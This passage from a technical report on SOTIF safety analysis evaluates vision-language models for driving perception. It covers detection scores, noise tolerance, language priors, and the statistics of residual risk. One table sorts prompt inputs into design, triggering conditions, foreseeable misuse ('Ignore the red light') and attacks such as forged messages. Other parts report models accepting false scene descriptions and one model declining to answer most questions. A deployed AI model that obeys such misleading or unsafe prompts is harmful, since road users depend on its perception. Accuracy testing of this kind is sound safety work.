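The VLMs may have had an advantage of their own, because they could have been trained on PeSOTIF's frames. The dataset is public, and some of its frames come from other public datasets and from accident videos posted online. Outsiders cannot check whether the training data included them.

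The scoring also differs because the prompt did not ask the VLMs for the confidence values that average precision normally relies on. A detector's mAP50 summarises its performance over many confidence cut-offs, whereas a VLM that returns an unranked list has only one. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between the two kinds of model therefore means very little.

### A ruler in the margin

Before sending an image to a VLM, the researchers shrank it to at most 800 by 600 pixels and drew a ruler along its top and left edges, with a mark at every tenth of the width and height. They prompted the model to use these marks when estimating coordinates.

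Without the ruler, Gemini 3's mAP50 fell from 0.695 to 0.525 and its mmAP50:95 from 0.407 to 0.307. Doubao's mAP50 fell from 0.535 to 0.391, and every other VLM in the test dropped below 0.25. RT-DETRv4, which never used the ruler, then led on all three scores.

The models may still have recognised many of the same objects, since a misplaced box counts as a miss even if its class is right. The loss still matters to a planner that needs positions. The ruler is therefore part of the perception component, and a carmaker relying on the higher score would have to draw the same ruler in the car and check that its marks stay legible against snow or glare.

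The test without the ruler covered only nine VLMs, because xAI had discontinued Grok 2 by then. A carmaker using a hosted model faces the same risk, since once the supplier withdraws the model, nobody can test it for triggering conditions discovered later.

### Distance and small objects

The prompt also required coordinates to two decimal places, which makes the scores unreliable for distant objects. In an image 800 pixels wide, one step of 0.01 is 8 pixels, so the narrowest box the model can output is 8 pixels wide. With a camera that covers 70 degrees, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 metres away spans only about 6 pixels. Rounding can also shift the box's centre by up to 4 pixels. With a 4-pixel shift, the IoU is at most about 0.26, and a pedestrian the model detected counts as missed.

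Questions about the scene avoid this problem because they do not require coordinates. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) tests models with simple questions about objects 5 to 50 metres away, such as whether anyone is crossing the road. It uses simulated images from CARLA and real ones from the driving dataset nuScenes. It concentrates on models with fewer than four billion parameters, which can run on a car's own computer.

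The best small model answered about 60% of the questions correctly, compared with about 85% for people. Only 23 people took part, and some of their errors came from wrong labels or from objects too dark to see, so 85% is a rough ceiling. The gap was widest for direction. Every model, including one with 78 billion parameters, performed close to chance when asked whether a person in a real image was walking left or right, while people were right 92% of the time. Walking direction shows whether a pedestrian at the edge of the lane is about to enter it or has just left it.

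In a follow-up study, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues looked for the cause inside six small VLMs (*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, 2026). They made pairs of simulated images that differed in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present, and trained linear decoders on the models' internal activity to distinguish the two images. The decoders worked well for whether an object was present but generally not for which way it faced. Presence also quickly became harder to decode as the object moved further away. Cercola and colleagues found near-perfect decoding in Alpamayo-1.5 for obstacles 8 to 30 metres ahead, and these results are a reason not to assume the same at 50 metres.

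Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish a perceptual failure, in which the decoder cannot find the information, from a cognitive failure, in which the decoder finds it but the model still answers incorrectly. The distinction guides the choice of remedy, as it does for Alpamayo-1.5, but here a cognitive failure calls for further training of the language side rather than the path generator. The information may still be present when a linear decoder fails, because the model could store it in a more complicated form.

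*Beyond Scene Priors* (2026) provides evidence on small objects, using a benchmark of four-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 96.3% of questions about traffic signals by day and 83.2% by night, but only 28.9% of questions about tiny roadside objects such as cones and debris.

Training the model on 34,749 similar questions raised its score for road signs from 86.8% to 94.1%, but left it at 28.4% for the roadside objects. *Beyond Scene Priors* attributes such failures to large backgrounds that drown out small details. However, the model still scored only 29.4% with an added module that steers it towards the relevant part of the image, so the explanation is doubtful for these objects. The questions are harder than simply reporting that something is there, because the wrong options come from the same scene as the right one. Even so, with scores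 this close to guessing, a carmaker has no basis for relying on such a model to report debris.

### Measuring how much noise a driving model tolerates

A score such as 28.9% covers a whole category of images, so a carmaker can't use it to decide where the ODD should end. To find that limit, testers have to increase one disturbance step by step until performance becomes unacceptable. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) did this with Alpamayo R1, using 1,996 recorded driving clips and eight disturbances. It measured path error, the average distance between the 64 planned waypoints and the path the recorded car took.

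| Disturbance | What it stands for | Mean path error | Clips with a deviation above 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean images | 2.00 m | – |
| Noise, σ = 10 | Ordinary sensor noise | 2.01 m | 18.8% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | Moderate noise | 2.07 m | 48.5% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | Heavy noise | 2.16 m | 61.0% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | Severe noise | 2.30 m | 70.6% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | Dusk or a tunnel entrance | 2.06 m | 51.7% |
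| Brightness × 1.6 | Sun glare | 2.06 m | 34.7% |
| Light fog | Visibility of about 500 m | 2.06 m | 18.1% |
| Heavy fog | Visibility of about 100 m | 2.09 m | 47.3% |

σ is the standard deviation of the random change to each pixel, presumably on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The glare test brightens the whole image evenly, so it does not reproduce headlight glare that washes out one patch of the image and leaves the rest readable.

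The deviations in the last column are less alarming than they look because each one is a total for the whole path. It is the square root of the summed squared distances, at 64 waypoints, between the path planned from the disturbed images and the one planned from clean images. Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, gives a typical distance per waypoint, so a deviation of 5 metres corresponds to about 0.6 metres. If the two paths drift apart steadily, they end about 1.1 metres apart. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe a deviation above 5 metres as enough for "multi-lane departure at highway speeds", but a steady drift at that limit would be less than the width of one lane.

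In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj used the same clips to set noise limits. They allowed mean path error to increase by up to 15%, which gives a limit of σ = 50 for all clips together.

To measure severity, they selected the 5,443 tests, about a third of the total, in which the disturbance changed the model's written explanation. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves, to the deviations in these tests. Using a standard criterion that penalises extra curves, they chose six, which they treat as severity bands.

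| Band | Share of these tests | Mean deviation | Typical distance per waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 35% | 5.3 m | 0.7 m |
| C1 | 31% | 16.0 m | 2.0 m |
| C2 | 17% | 29.4 m | 3.7 m |
| C3 | 11% | 47.2 m | 5.9 m |
| C4 | 4% | 76.0 m | 9.5 m |
| C5 | 1% | 124.2 m | 15.5 m |

Of the six bands, C4 and C5 count as severe. The bands may not correspond to distinct kinds of failure, because a smooth distribution with a long tail also takes several bell curves to fit. They are still useful as cut-offs because averages can hide the tail. Among tests with a changed explanation, severe noise and extra brightness led to similar mean deviations of 23.3 and 21.0 metres, but 7.5% of the noise cases fell in the severe bands, compared with 4.9% of the brightness cases.

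### Why stop signals and lane keeping differ

The next table gives the results by driving situation. The allowed increase is 15% of each situation's path error on clean images. The severe share is the percentage, among tests where the explanation changed, that fall into C4 or C5.

| Situation | Clips | Allowed increase in error | Noise limit σ (95% interval) | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
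| Lane keeping | 213 | 0.20 m | 50 (10–70) | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 0.26 m | 50 (30–70) | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 0.23 m | 70 (30–70) | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 0.47 m | 70 (50–70) | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 0.37 m | 70 (50–70) | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 0.32 m | 70 (50–70) | 8.8% |
| Nudging right | 7 | 0.29 m | 30 (30–70) | 13.6% |

Responses to stop signals tolerate more noise than lane keeping does, but have about four times the share of severe deviations. Priyadershi and Frtunikj explain that a traffic light stands out enough to remain recognizable despite noise, so mistakes are rare, but a mistake can make the vehicle drive on when it should stop. Lane keeping depends on subtler cues, so it degrades at lower noise levels, but the path shifts only slightly.

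A calculation supports their account of severity. A car that continues at 10 m/s covers 64 metres in the 6.4 seconds of the planned path. If it brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead, it stops after 20 metres. The two paths end 44 metres apart and have a total deviation of about 170 metres, which is in the highest band. Lane keeping rarely involves a choice between two such different paths.

The claim that mistakes at stop signals are rare has less support. Disturbances changed the model's explanation in 25% of the stop-signal tests and 26% of the lane-keeping tests. Severe deviations with a changed explanation therefore made up about 2.9% of all stop-signal tests and 0.8% of all lane-keeping tests, so the rate was still almost four times as high at stop signals.

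The higher noise limit at stop signals also depends on setting the budget at 15% of the clean error. The clean error is larger at stop signals, so the budget allows an increase of 0.37 metres there, compared with 0.20 metres for lane keeping. In *Lost in Fog*, the error at stop signals rose by up to 0.36 metres, just within the budget. Under the lane-keeping budget, stop signals would also have failed at σ = 70.

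The limits are uncertain. The interval for lane keeping covers the whole range tested, and the stop-signal limit was 70 in only 56% of the resampled datasets. The researchers tested no noise stronger than 70, so a limit of 70 means only that the model had not yet exceeded its budget. The result for nudging right, in which the car moves over slightly to pass something like a parked vehicle, comes from seven clips.

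Even the overall limit of 50 could change with a small difference in the measured error. Across the clips with a classified situation, the mean error at σ = 70 was 2.214 metres, 5 millimetres over the budget of 2.209 metres. In a separate set of runs for *Lost in Fog*, severe noise raised the error from 2.01 to 2.23 metres, or 11%, which would have put the overall limit at 70 under the same rule.

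Path deviation is also a poor measure of harm. If noise makes a car drift steadily sideways until it is 1 metre off its path, the total deviation is under 5 metres, which is typical of the mildest band. But a car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so it could end up in the path of oncoming traffic. Stopping at a green light and running a red one can also produce the same deviation, although running the red is usually far more dangerous. None of the tests let the car drive on to a possible collision, so the severe shares measure how often the plan changed greatly rather than how often an accident would result.

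### A limit and a severity for each situation

These weaknesses affect the numbers more than the approach. A single limit for the whole ODD would still treat stop signals and passing alike, because both tolerated the strongest noise tested, even though their shares of severe cases differed more than threefold. For each driving situation, an analyst needs both the threshold at which performance becomes unacceptable and the severity of what happens beyond it.

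The stationary-obstacle function shows how to express both in terms of the vehicle. Suppose glare of a certain strength reduces the distance at which the VLM reliably reports a stopped van from 50 metres to 30. With the 0.5-second delay and normal braking assumed earlier, a car travelling at 15 m/s hits the van at 24 km/h. A car travelling at 10 m/s stops in 17.5 metres, 12.5 metres short of the van. The glare is therefore a triggering condition only for the faster car, even though the perception result is the same for both.

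The threshold for each speed is the strongest glare at which the VLM still reports obstacles far enough away, with no more consecutive missed reports than the car can tolerate. The severity is the impact speed when the VLM fails to do so. Unlike a 15% budget, neither quantity depends on how well the model drives on clean images.

Each type of disturbance also needs its own entry. In the Alpamayo R1 tests, fog most affected stop signals and passing, while heavy noise most affected nudging right. A remedy's effect can depend on the disturbance's strength too. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six standard image filters, none of which helped significantly overall. The filters reduced the deviation by 9.8 metres where it had been above 30 metres, but increased it by 7.9 metres where it had been below 10. Running a filter all the time could therefore worsen the mild cases, which are more common.

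The number of tests grows quickly with this approach, since seven situations and eight disturbances already make 56 combinations. Analysts can reduce it by starting with situations where a wrong report leads to a high impact speed, and by using finer steps near the expected threshold than the noise study's 20-unit steps. For the stationary-obstacle function, the resulting rule could permit driving in this glare at 10 m/s but not at 15 m/s, instead of excluding glare from the ODD altogether.

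## Triggering conditions in the prompt and the model

A VLM can also miss an obstacle in a sharp, well-lit image because of the question's wording or the way software arranged the camera frames.

### Answers that owe little to the image

Suppose the prompt asks whether the lane ahead is clear. It nearly always is, so a model can answer "clear" without using the image and usually be right. This tendency to answer from the question and from what typical scenes contain is a language prior. In the notation used earlier for a VLM's output, the prior dominates when

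P(answer | image, prompt) ≈ P(answer | prompt)

If 990 of 1,000 test frames show a clear lane, a model that always answers "clear" scores 99% and misses every obstacle.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark called DriveBench to look for language priors in 12 VLMs. The models were tested with clean images, 15 kinds of degradation (including fog, a blocked lens and lost frames) and completely black images. A language model graded the answers. GPT-4o's planning answers scored 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 on average with degraded ones and 73.2 with black ones.

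A grader of this kind may give high scores to fluent advice that is sensible on any road, such as keeping a safe distance. Multiple-choice questions reduce this risk. The table gives accuracy on three-option perception questions, where guessing would score about 33%. People scored 93.3% with clean images.

| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
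| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

The first four models scored almost as well without the image, so a steady score in fog is not evidence that they are robust. The questions named the camera in which an object appeared and its position in the picture, and Xie and colleagues suggest that models can use this to guess how the object is moving.

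The other three did use the image. Two of them fell well below 33%, perhaps because they often declined to choose an option. Declining is the right response to a black image, although the benchmark would count it as an error.

Mentioning the degradation in the question also changed the answers. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average, and models more often replied that they could not answer from the image. A few words in the prompt can thus lead a model to abstain instead of guessing, but another component in the car must first detect that the camera is dirty.

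These are early results from models released in 2024 or before. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 questions per test, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The problem persists in later tests, and not only in driving. On 960 general questions, the models in *HumanVQA* (2026) scored 49 to 60% without the image and 57 to 94% with it. In the paired driving test by Nguyen and colleagues described earlier, five newer models still answered 30 to 71% of the questions when evidence they needed was missing. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of motion questions correctly when it had enough frames, but it handled only 1% of the motion pairs correctly because it almost never abstained when the necessary frames were missing.

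Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two models and cut these unsupported answers to below 2% in both, so training can reduce a VLM's reliance on its language prior.

### Models that lean towards yes or no

In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. They added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear daytime scenes and left everything else the same. The models changed 29% of their answers on average, ranging from 13% for Moondream to 39% for PaliGemma.

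A low rate of changed answers is not necessarily bad, because some answers should stay the same in fog. PaliGemma changed its answers most often and still had one of the lower accuracies. Splitting accuracy by the correct answer is more informative. On questions about junctions in nuScenes, Moondream was right 92% of the time when the answer was yes and 14% of the time when it was no. SmolVLM was right 41% of the time when the answer was yes and 84% of the time when it was no.

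A model that leans towards answering yes can miss objects or invent them, depending on the prompt. It misses obstacles when the question is "Is the lane clear?" and invents them when the question is "Is there an obstacle in the lane?"

All six models also did better on night scenes than on clear daytime ones, the opposite of what one would expect from optics. Gangisetty and colleagues attribute this to "yes" being the right answer more often at night, when drivers need headlights and lower speeds. That can't be the whole explanation, because SmolVLM showed the same pattern even though it leaned towards "no".

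In SOTIF terms, a language prior is a performance insufficiency. Its triggering condition is a scene in which the usual answer is wrong, such as a mattress in an otherwise empty lane, even if the mattress is clearly visible. Testers therefore need pairs of scenes that differ only in the obstacle. They should also repeat the test with black images, since any accuracy above guessing must then come from the question.

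### Rewording, negation and false descriptions

Gangisetty and colleagues also wrote two paraphrases and one negated version of each question. The models' answers were 79 to 87% consistent across paraphrases on the weather questions, but only 55 to 61% consistent on the nuScenes questions. A carmaker therefore cannot assume that a new wording is safe just because it means the same as the old one.

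The models did worse on negation. Their accuracy on negated weather questions ranged from 37 to 73%, and only Qwen2.5-VL-7B was clearly better than chance. A prompt such as "Report when the lane is not clear" is therefore riskier than it appears.

A prompt can also contain a false statement about the scene. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in the perception-induction task of their benchmark, SCD-Bench. The prompt either mentions an absent object, such as a police officer directing traffic, or misdescribes the whole scene, for instance as an open highway with no parked vehicles. A response counts as safe only if it firmly rejects the description.

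| Model | Rejects a false object | Rejects a false scene |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 92.6% | 97.7% |
| Molmo-7B | 82.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.7% | 77.7% |
| InternVL2-4B | 2.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The smallest models, which are the easiest to run in a car, accepted almost every description. The high scores are harder to interpret because the task contains only false descriptions, so a model that contradicted every statement would score 100%. GPT-4o also graded all the answers, including its own, although human graders agreed with it 99.74% of the time. All these models are now old, so the results are mainly useful as a reason to repeat the test on a current one.

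In a car, the prompt can contain a false description even when nobody intends to mislead the model. Software may insert an outdated map note that the road is closed to pedestrians. An earlier answer of "clear" may still be in the prompt when somebody steps into the lane. If the model accepts a false description, it will report a nonexistent obstacle when the description mentions one, or miss a real obstacle when the description says the road is empty.

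### The number, spacing and layout of frames

Software also sets how many camera frames the model receives and how they are arranged. Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, measured the effect of these settings on more than 25 VLMs. Each model answered seven multiple-choice questions about a short sequence, such as whether the car was accelerating.

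| Input choice | Comparison | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of frames | 3 or 4 instead of 1 | 31.5% higher, with no further gain beyond 4 |
| Time between frames | 1 s instead of 0.2 s | 59.2% instead of 50.7% |
| Presentation | One combined image instead of separate ones | 6.0% higher |
| Layout | A single row instead of a square grid | Higher |

The gains of 31.5% and 6.0% appear to be relative, not percentage points. Brusnicki and colleagues also recommend images 720 pixels high as the best compromise, but they list no tested resolution between 540 and 1,080.

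The most accurate frame spacing is not always the safest. Four frames taken 1 second apart span 3 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 45 metres. An obstacle that comes into range at 50 metres would appear in all four frames only when it was 5 metres away. With frames 0.2 seconds apart, it would appear in all four at 41 metres, which is more than the 36 metres the car needs to stop. A model might report the obstacle from the newest frame alone, but a test on sequences that show the same objects throughout would not show whether it does.

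Brusnicki and colleagues did not shuffle the frames, so the effect of a wrong frame order is unknown. However, accuracy was lower for square grids, which they attribute to the grid's ambiguous reading order, even though the prompt stated the order. This gives some reason to expect that a wrong frame order would also have an effect.

The best model answered 57% of the questions correctly, and the human evaluators answered 54 to 65% correctly. Many of the questions may be hard to answer from a few frames, and some labels may be wrong because they come from written captions rather than the car's sensors. The human results may also be unreliable, since two evaluators who viewed the scenes in different formats have identical scores in every column, which looks like a copying error.

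Refusals also affected the ranking. GPT-4o scored 42%, lower than the smaller GPT-4o mini at 55%, mainly because it often chose "none of the above". Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer more than 90% of the time, so the researchers excluded it. They attribute its refusals to safety filters, but declining may sometimes have been the right response to a question about acceleration.

### Is the information missing or unused?

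When a new wording or layout corrects an error, the engineer still does not know whether the model failed to encode the obstacle or encoded it but did not use it. The decoder tests by Theodoridis and colleagues, described earlier, can distinguish these cases because they compare what a decoder finds in a model's final layer with the model's one-word answer.

One set of images showed a truck with its left or right indicator lit. At 5 metres, the linear decoder for InternVL3.5 identified the correct side almost every time, but the model's own answers were close to chance. This is a cognitive failure, so a better prompt might correct it. At 20 metres or more, the models' image encoders no longer held enough information for a linear decoder to tell the sides apart, so a better prompt is unlikely to help.

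The question may also affect how well a model detects an object. In Ovis2.5, the decoder's accuracy for a pedestrian 50 metres away, corrected for guessing, rose by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the question indicates what the model has to find. If so, a model given a specific question could detect a distant pedestrian that it would miss if the question were vague. They did not compare specific with vague questions, so an engineer would have to test this.

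Theodoridis and colleagues tested whether the models use the information a decoder finds by changing the models' internal activity along the direction the decoder had learned. In one example, Ovis2.5's description of a country road no longer mentioned the pedestrian but still included the barn and the cornfields, so the model's answer does depend on that signal. The same intervention did not work for which way a person or bicycle was facing.

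Although the decoders learned from simulated images, those that detected whether a pedestrian was present were correct on 82 to 98% of real images taken at about 5 metres. One of the models had extra training on driving and two had extra training on spatial reasoning, but all three showed broadly the same weaknesses as the others.

### Eight rules and three models

The experiment by Mahawatta Dona and colleagues on 1,000 daytime images from nuScenes shows how difficult it can be to separate the model's errors from the prompt's effects. Three of the prompt's eight rules, on sidewalks, the comma-separated format and empty output, came up earlier. The others told the model to:

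- list only objects at road level
- include traffic lights wherever they are, if their colour is distinguishable
- choose from the given object types
- repeat a name for each object of that type

- be precise and thorough, but leave out objects that aren't clearly visible

The score compares the model's list L with the human list G:

H = |L \ G| + |G \ L|

Normalised rate = H / |G ∪ L|

The first term counts reported objects that are not in the image, and the second counts missed ones. Suppose an image shows three cars, a pedestrian and a red traffic light, and the model outputs "car, car, bus, traffic light red". The output includes a bus that is not there and omits one car and the pedestrian, so H = 3. The image and the output together contain six different objects (three cars, the pedestrian, the light and the bus), so the normalised rate is 3/6, or 50%.

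| Model | Perfect answers | Mean normalised rate | Invented objects | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 73.3% | 1,418 | 2,862 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 50.8% | 154 | 2,123 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 28.7% | 41.0% | 252 | 1,591 |

GPT-4o missed about 14 objects for every one it invented. Both errors may be more common than these numbers show, because the lists don't record where objects are. If a model misses a car ahead and invents one at the side of the road, the two errors cancel out.

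The score also treats all errors alike. GPT-4.5-preview has a better normalised rate than GPT-4o because it missed 532 fewer objects, but it also invented 98 more. Invented objects can cause needless hard braking, so a carmaker worried about that might not consider GPT-4.5-preview an improvement.

Some of the omissions may come from the prompt. Its eighth and last rule is to leave out anything not clearly visible, and a model that applied this rule cautiously would omit distant cars and half-hidden cyclists. The annotators followed the same rule but may have judged visibility differently from the model. Their perfect agreement does not settle this, because each labelled half the images and then checked the other's labels. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues did not test other prompts, so it is unknown how many of GPT-4o's 2,123 omissions a different eighth rule would have prevented.

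These three models are old, but the comparison is easy to repeat with a newer model and several prompts.

In the study's self-check, LLaVA listed the objects in each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the first list was consistent with each of the other four. The check accepted 62 of the 1,000 first lists, and 57 of those were correct. It rejected the other 938, and 633 of those were correct. It therefore accepted 57 of the 690 correct lists, a recall of about 8%.

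These counts conflict with the main results, because they imply that LLaVA gave 690 correct lists, while a 7.8% rate of perfect answers would give only 78. Either the self-check used a much looser definition of a correct list or one of the figures is wrong. If only 78 lists were correct and the 57 were among them, recall would be 73%, so the reported 8% is not reliable. But the number of rejections does not depend on the definition. A car that treated each rejected list as "cannot tell" would have had a usable answer for about 6% of the images.

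Consistency is also a poor test for a language prior. A model that always answers "clear" gives five identical answers and passes.

### Design, triggering condition or misuse

In a SOTIF analysis, a prompt can be part of the design, a triggering condition or misuse. The worksheet already separated fixed prompts from text that changes during driving, but a full classification also depends on who supplied the text.

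| Source of the words | Example | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, as fixed text | "Leave out objects that aren't clearly visible" | Design; harmful wording is an insufficiency of specification |
| The car's software, during driving | An outdated note that the road is closed to pedestrians | Triggering condition |
| A user making an ordinary request | "Follow the white car" when there are two | Triggering condition |
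| A user making an improper but predictable request | "Ignore the red light" from a driver in a hurry | Reasonably foreseeable direct misuse |
| Somebody who intends harm | A forged message that the road is empty | Attack, outside SOTIF |

Fixed text in a prompt can cause harm in some scenes and not in others. For example, a rule to report only clearly visible objects may be harmless at noon but lead the model to omit a pedestrian in glare. In that case, the glare is the triggering condition and the rule is the insufficiency, so the remedy is to rewrite the rule and repeat the tests.

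When the software inserts text into the prompt, analysts have to examine both the text and the template that presents it. The outdated note is the triggering condition, because it is specific to one drive. The template that presents the note as fact is part of the design, and engineers can change it, for example by adding the note's age or by leaving such notes out of the perception prompt.

A SOTIF analysis needs to distinguish vague requests from deliberate misuse, which SCD-Bench does not do. Zhang and colleagues count every unsafe response as a successful attack, even when the user has only been vague. GPT-4o responded with a clarifying question in only 42% of the cases where a command referred to an unclear or absent object. An analyst who adopted their label would exclude these vague requests from the SOTIF analysis, although they are probably the most common of all. An order to ignore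 a red light goes against the intended use, but it still belongs in the analysis, as direct misuse, if developers can foresee it. GPT-4o rejected 99% of such openly illegal orders, while Qwen2-VL-7B rejected only 18%.

Deliberate attacks fall under cybersecurity, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers for road vehicles. The boundary between SOTIF and cybersecurity can be hard to draw because the same text might change a model's answer whether it appears in a truck advertisement or on an attacker's sticker. A workable rule is to keep an input in the SOTIF analysis if normal traffic or an honest user could produce it, and to share the test results with the security team.

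## Estimating the risk from scenarios nobody has found

A worksheet of triggering conditions covers only area 2, the known hazardous scenarios, however long it grows. Clause 11 of ISO 21448 concerns area 3, the hazardous scenarios that the team has not identified. The manufacturer has to show, with sufficient confidence, that the risk from them meets the acceptance criteria. It can't test these scenarios one by one, so it needs a statistical argument that the car will rarely encounter them.

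The standard doesn't explain how to measure area 3. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) point out in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* that it suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no metric for how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur. A count alone would not be enough, because risk also depends on how often a car meets each scenario. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) note in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of an area in ISO's diagram represents a number of scenarios, not a risk.

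Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 papers on generating test scenarios and concluded that the generated scenarios do not meet the standard's requirements. The scenarios should both cover the whole ODD and help find hazardous behaviour. Techniques that search for dangerous situations tend to find only a few kinds and leave the rest of the ODD unexplored. Techniques that systematically combine scenario elements explore more of the ODD but are not designed to find hazards. Every automated approach also left out something that matters on real roads, such as gravel, motorbikes, snow or a broken bulb in a traffic light.

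The statistical tools have improved since that review, but companies still have no agreed way to decide when they have tested enough. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. The practitioners described several ways to expand a scenario collection, but none reported an established method for deciding when it covers enough. Some looked for the point where more mileage stopped producing surprises, and some relied partly on experience. Nine interviews are too few to represent an industry, although six of the companies have more than 10,000 employees.

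### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

An acceptance criterion sets a limit on harm, such as a maximum number of injuries per hour of driving. A validation target is the result a particular test must reach before the manufacturer can argue that the car meets the criterion.

ISO 21448 accepts several rationales for choosing the risk limit. GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as good overall as a comparable existing one. A positive risk balance requires the system to prevent more harm than it causes, usually compared with human drivers. Minimum endogenous mortality relates the limit to the rate at which people die anyway, and ALARP requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. In *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*, Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues (2023) found no consensus on one method or set of metrics. In *On Quantification for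 SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) observe that the standard permits purely qualitative criteria, although it strongly promotes quantitative ones.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through ISO's example of an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. It may do so no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Suppose a country's drivers cover 500 billion kilometres a year and have 250,000 such collisions, or one every 2 million kilometres. The limit A is then one needless braking per 2 million kilometres. If these events are independent and occur at a constant rate, the distance to drive without a single one is

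τ = −ln(α) / A

where α is the accepted probability that a system exactly at the limit passes by luck. ISO's example uses 67% confidence (α = 0.33), which requires 2.2 million kilometres. At 95% confidence the distance is 6 million, and at 99% it is 9.2 million. The standard sets no minimum confidence, so this choice alone can change the amount of driving fourfold.

The calculations below use an illustrative limit of 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, or one injury per 10 million hours. Civil aviation has a stricter limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures.

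### What a test without failures proves

The same reasoning applies to separate trials, such as encounters with an obstacle. If the component fails with probability p in each trial, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, but not that it is zero. After 300, they could claim only that it is at most 1%.

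The rule is impractical when applied directly to injuries. A limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires 30 million hours of driving without an injury, which would take 100 cars 34 years of driving day and night. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, which suggests about as much road testing for Level 3 as for today's Level 2 assistance systems. That amount may be practical, but it doesn't follow from this calculation.

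Testers also have to decide in advance how to handle a failure. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 trials to support the same 0.1% bound. If testers instead plan 3,000 trials but extend the test to 4,740 after one failure, a component with a true failure rate of 0.1% has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Sequential tests avoid this problem because their rules for continuing or stopping are fixed before the first trial.

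### Splitting the risk into parts

Testers can reduce the driving by estimating the steps that lead to harm separately. For one triggering condition,

risk per hour = f × p × h

where f is how often the condition occurs, p is the probability that the VLM then misses the obstacle for long enough to cause hazardous behaviour, and h is the probability that this behaviour injures someone. If low sun coincides with an obstacle in the lane once in 100 hours, f is 0.01. If the driver or another system prevents injury in 99 of 100 such cases, h is also 0.01. The risk is then 10⁻⁴ × p, so a limit of 10⁻⁷ requires p to be at most 10⁻³, and about 3,000 independent encounters without a hazardous miss would support it.

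Collecting 3,000 such encounters on ordinary roads would take 300,000 hours, a hundredth of the original 30 million. This reduction comes entirely from h. Engineers can avoid most of the remaining hours by placing obstacles on a test track in low sun, provided the staged encounters are as difficult as real ones.

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) introduced this separation of road statistics from component statistics, and ISO adopted it in Annex C. The annex also explains how to combine uncertain estimates. If engineers bound f and p at 97.5% confidence each, the combined result holds with at least 95% confidence.

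Uncertainty in f can increase the number of trials needed. Suppose the estimate of 0.01 rests on ten encounters in 1,000 hours. The 97.5% upper bound for f is then about 0.018, which lowers the limit for p to 5.4 × 10⁻⁴. Showing that p is below this limit with 97.5% confidence takes about 6,800 clean trials, more than twice the original number. The calculation still relies on an assumed value for h.

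Putze and colleagues criticise another calculation in Annex C, which divides the harm limit by the probabilities of exposure, loss of control and severity. It assumes that these probabilities come from field data and don't depend on the system. But a car whose route planner favours highways meets more trucks and fewer pedestrians, so the system affects its exposure. The annex also leaves out some of the conditions that its probabilities depend on. In the low-sun example, h must be the probability of injury after a miss in low sun. If low sun often coincides with the evening rush, when more people are crossing the road, h could be 0.05 instead of 0.01, and the limit for p falls to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

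The annex also considers only one hazardous behaviour, while a car has many. Putze and colleagues replace the single product with a sum over every identified combination of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E:

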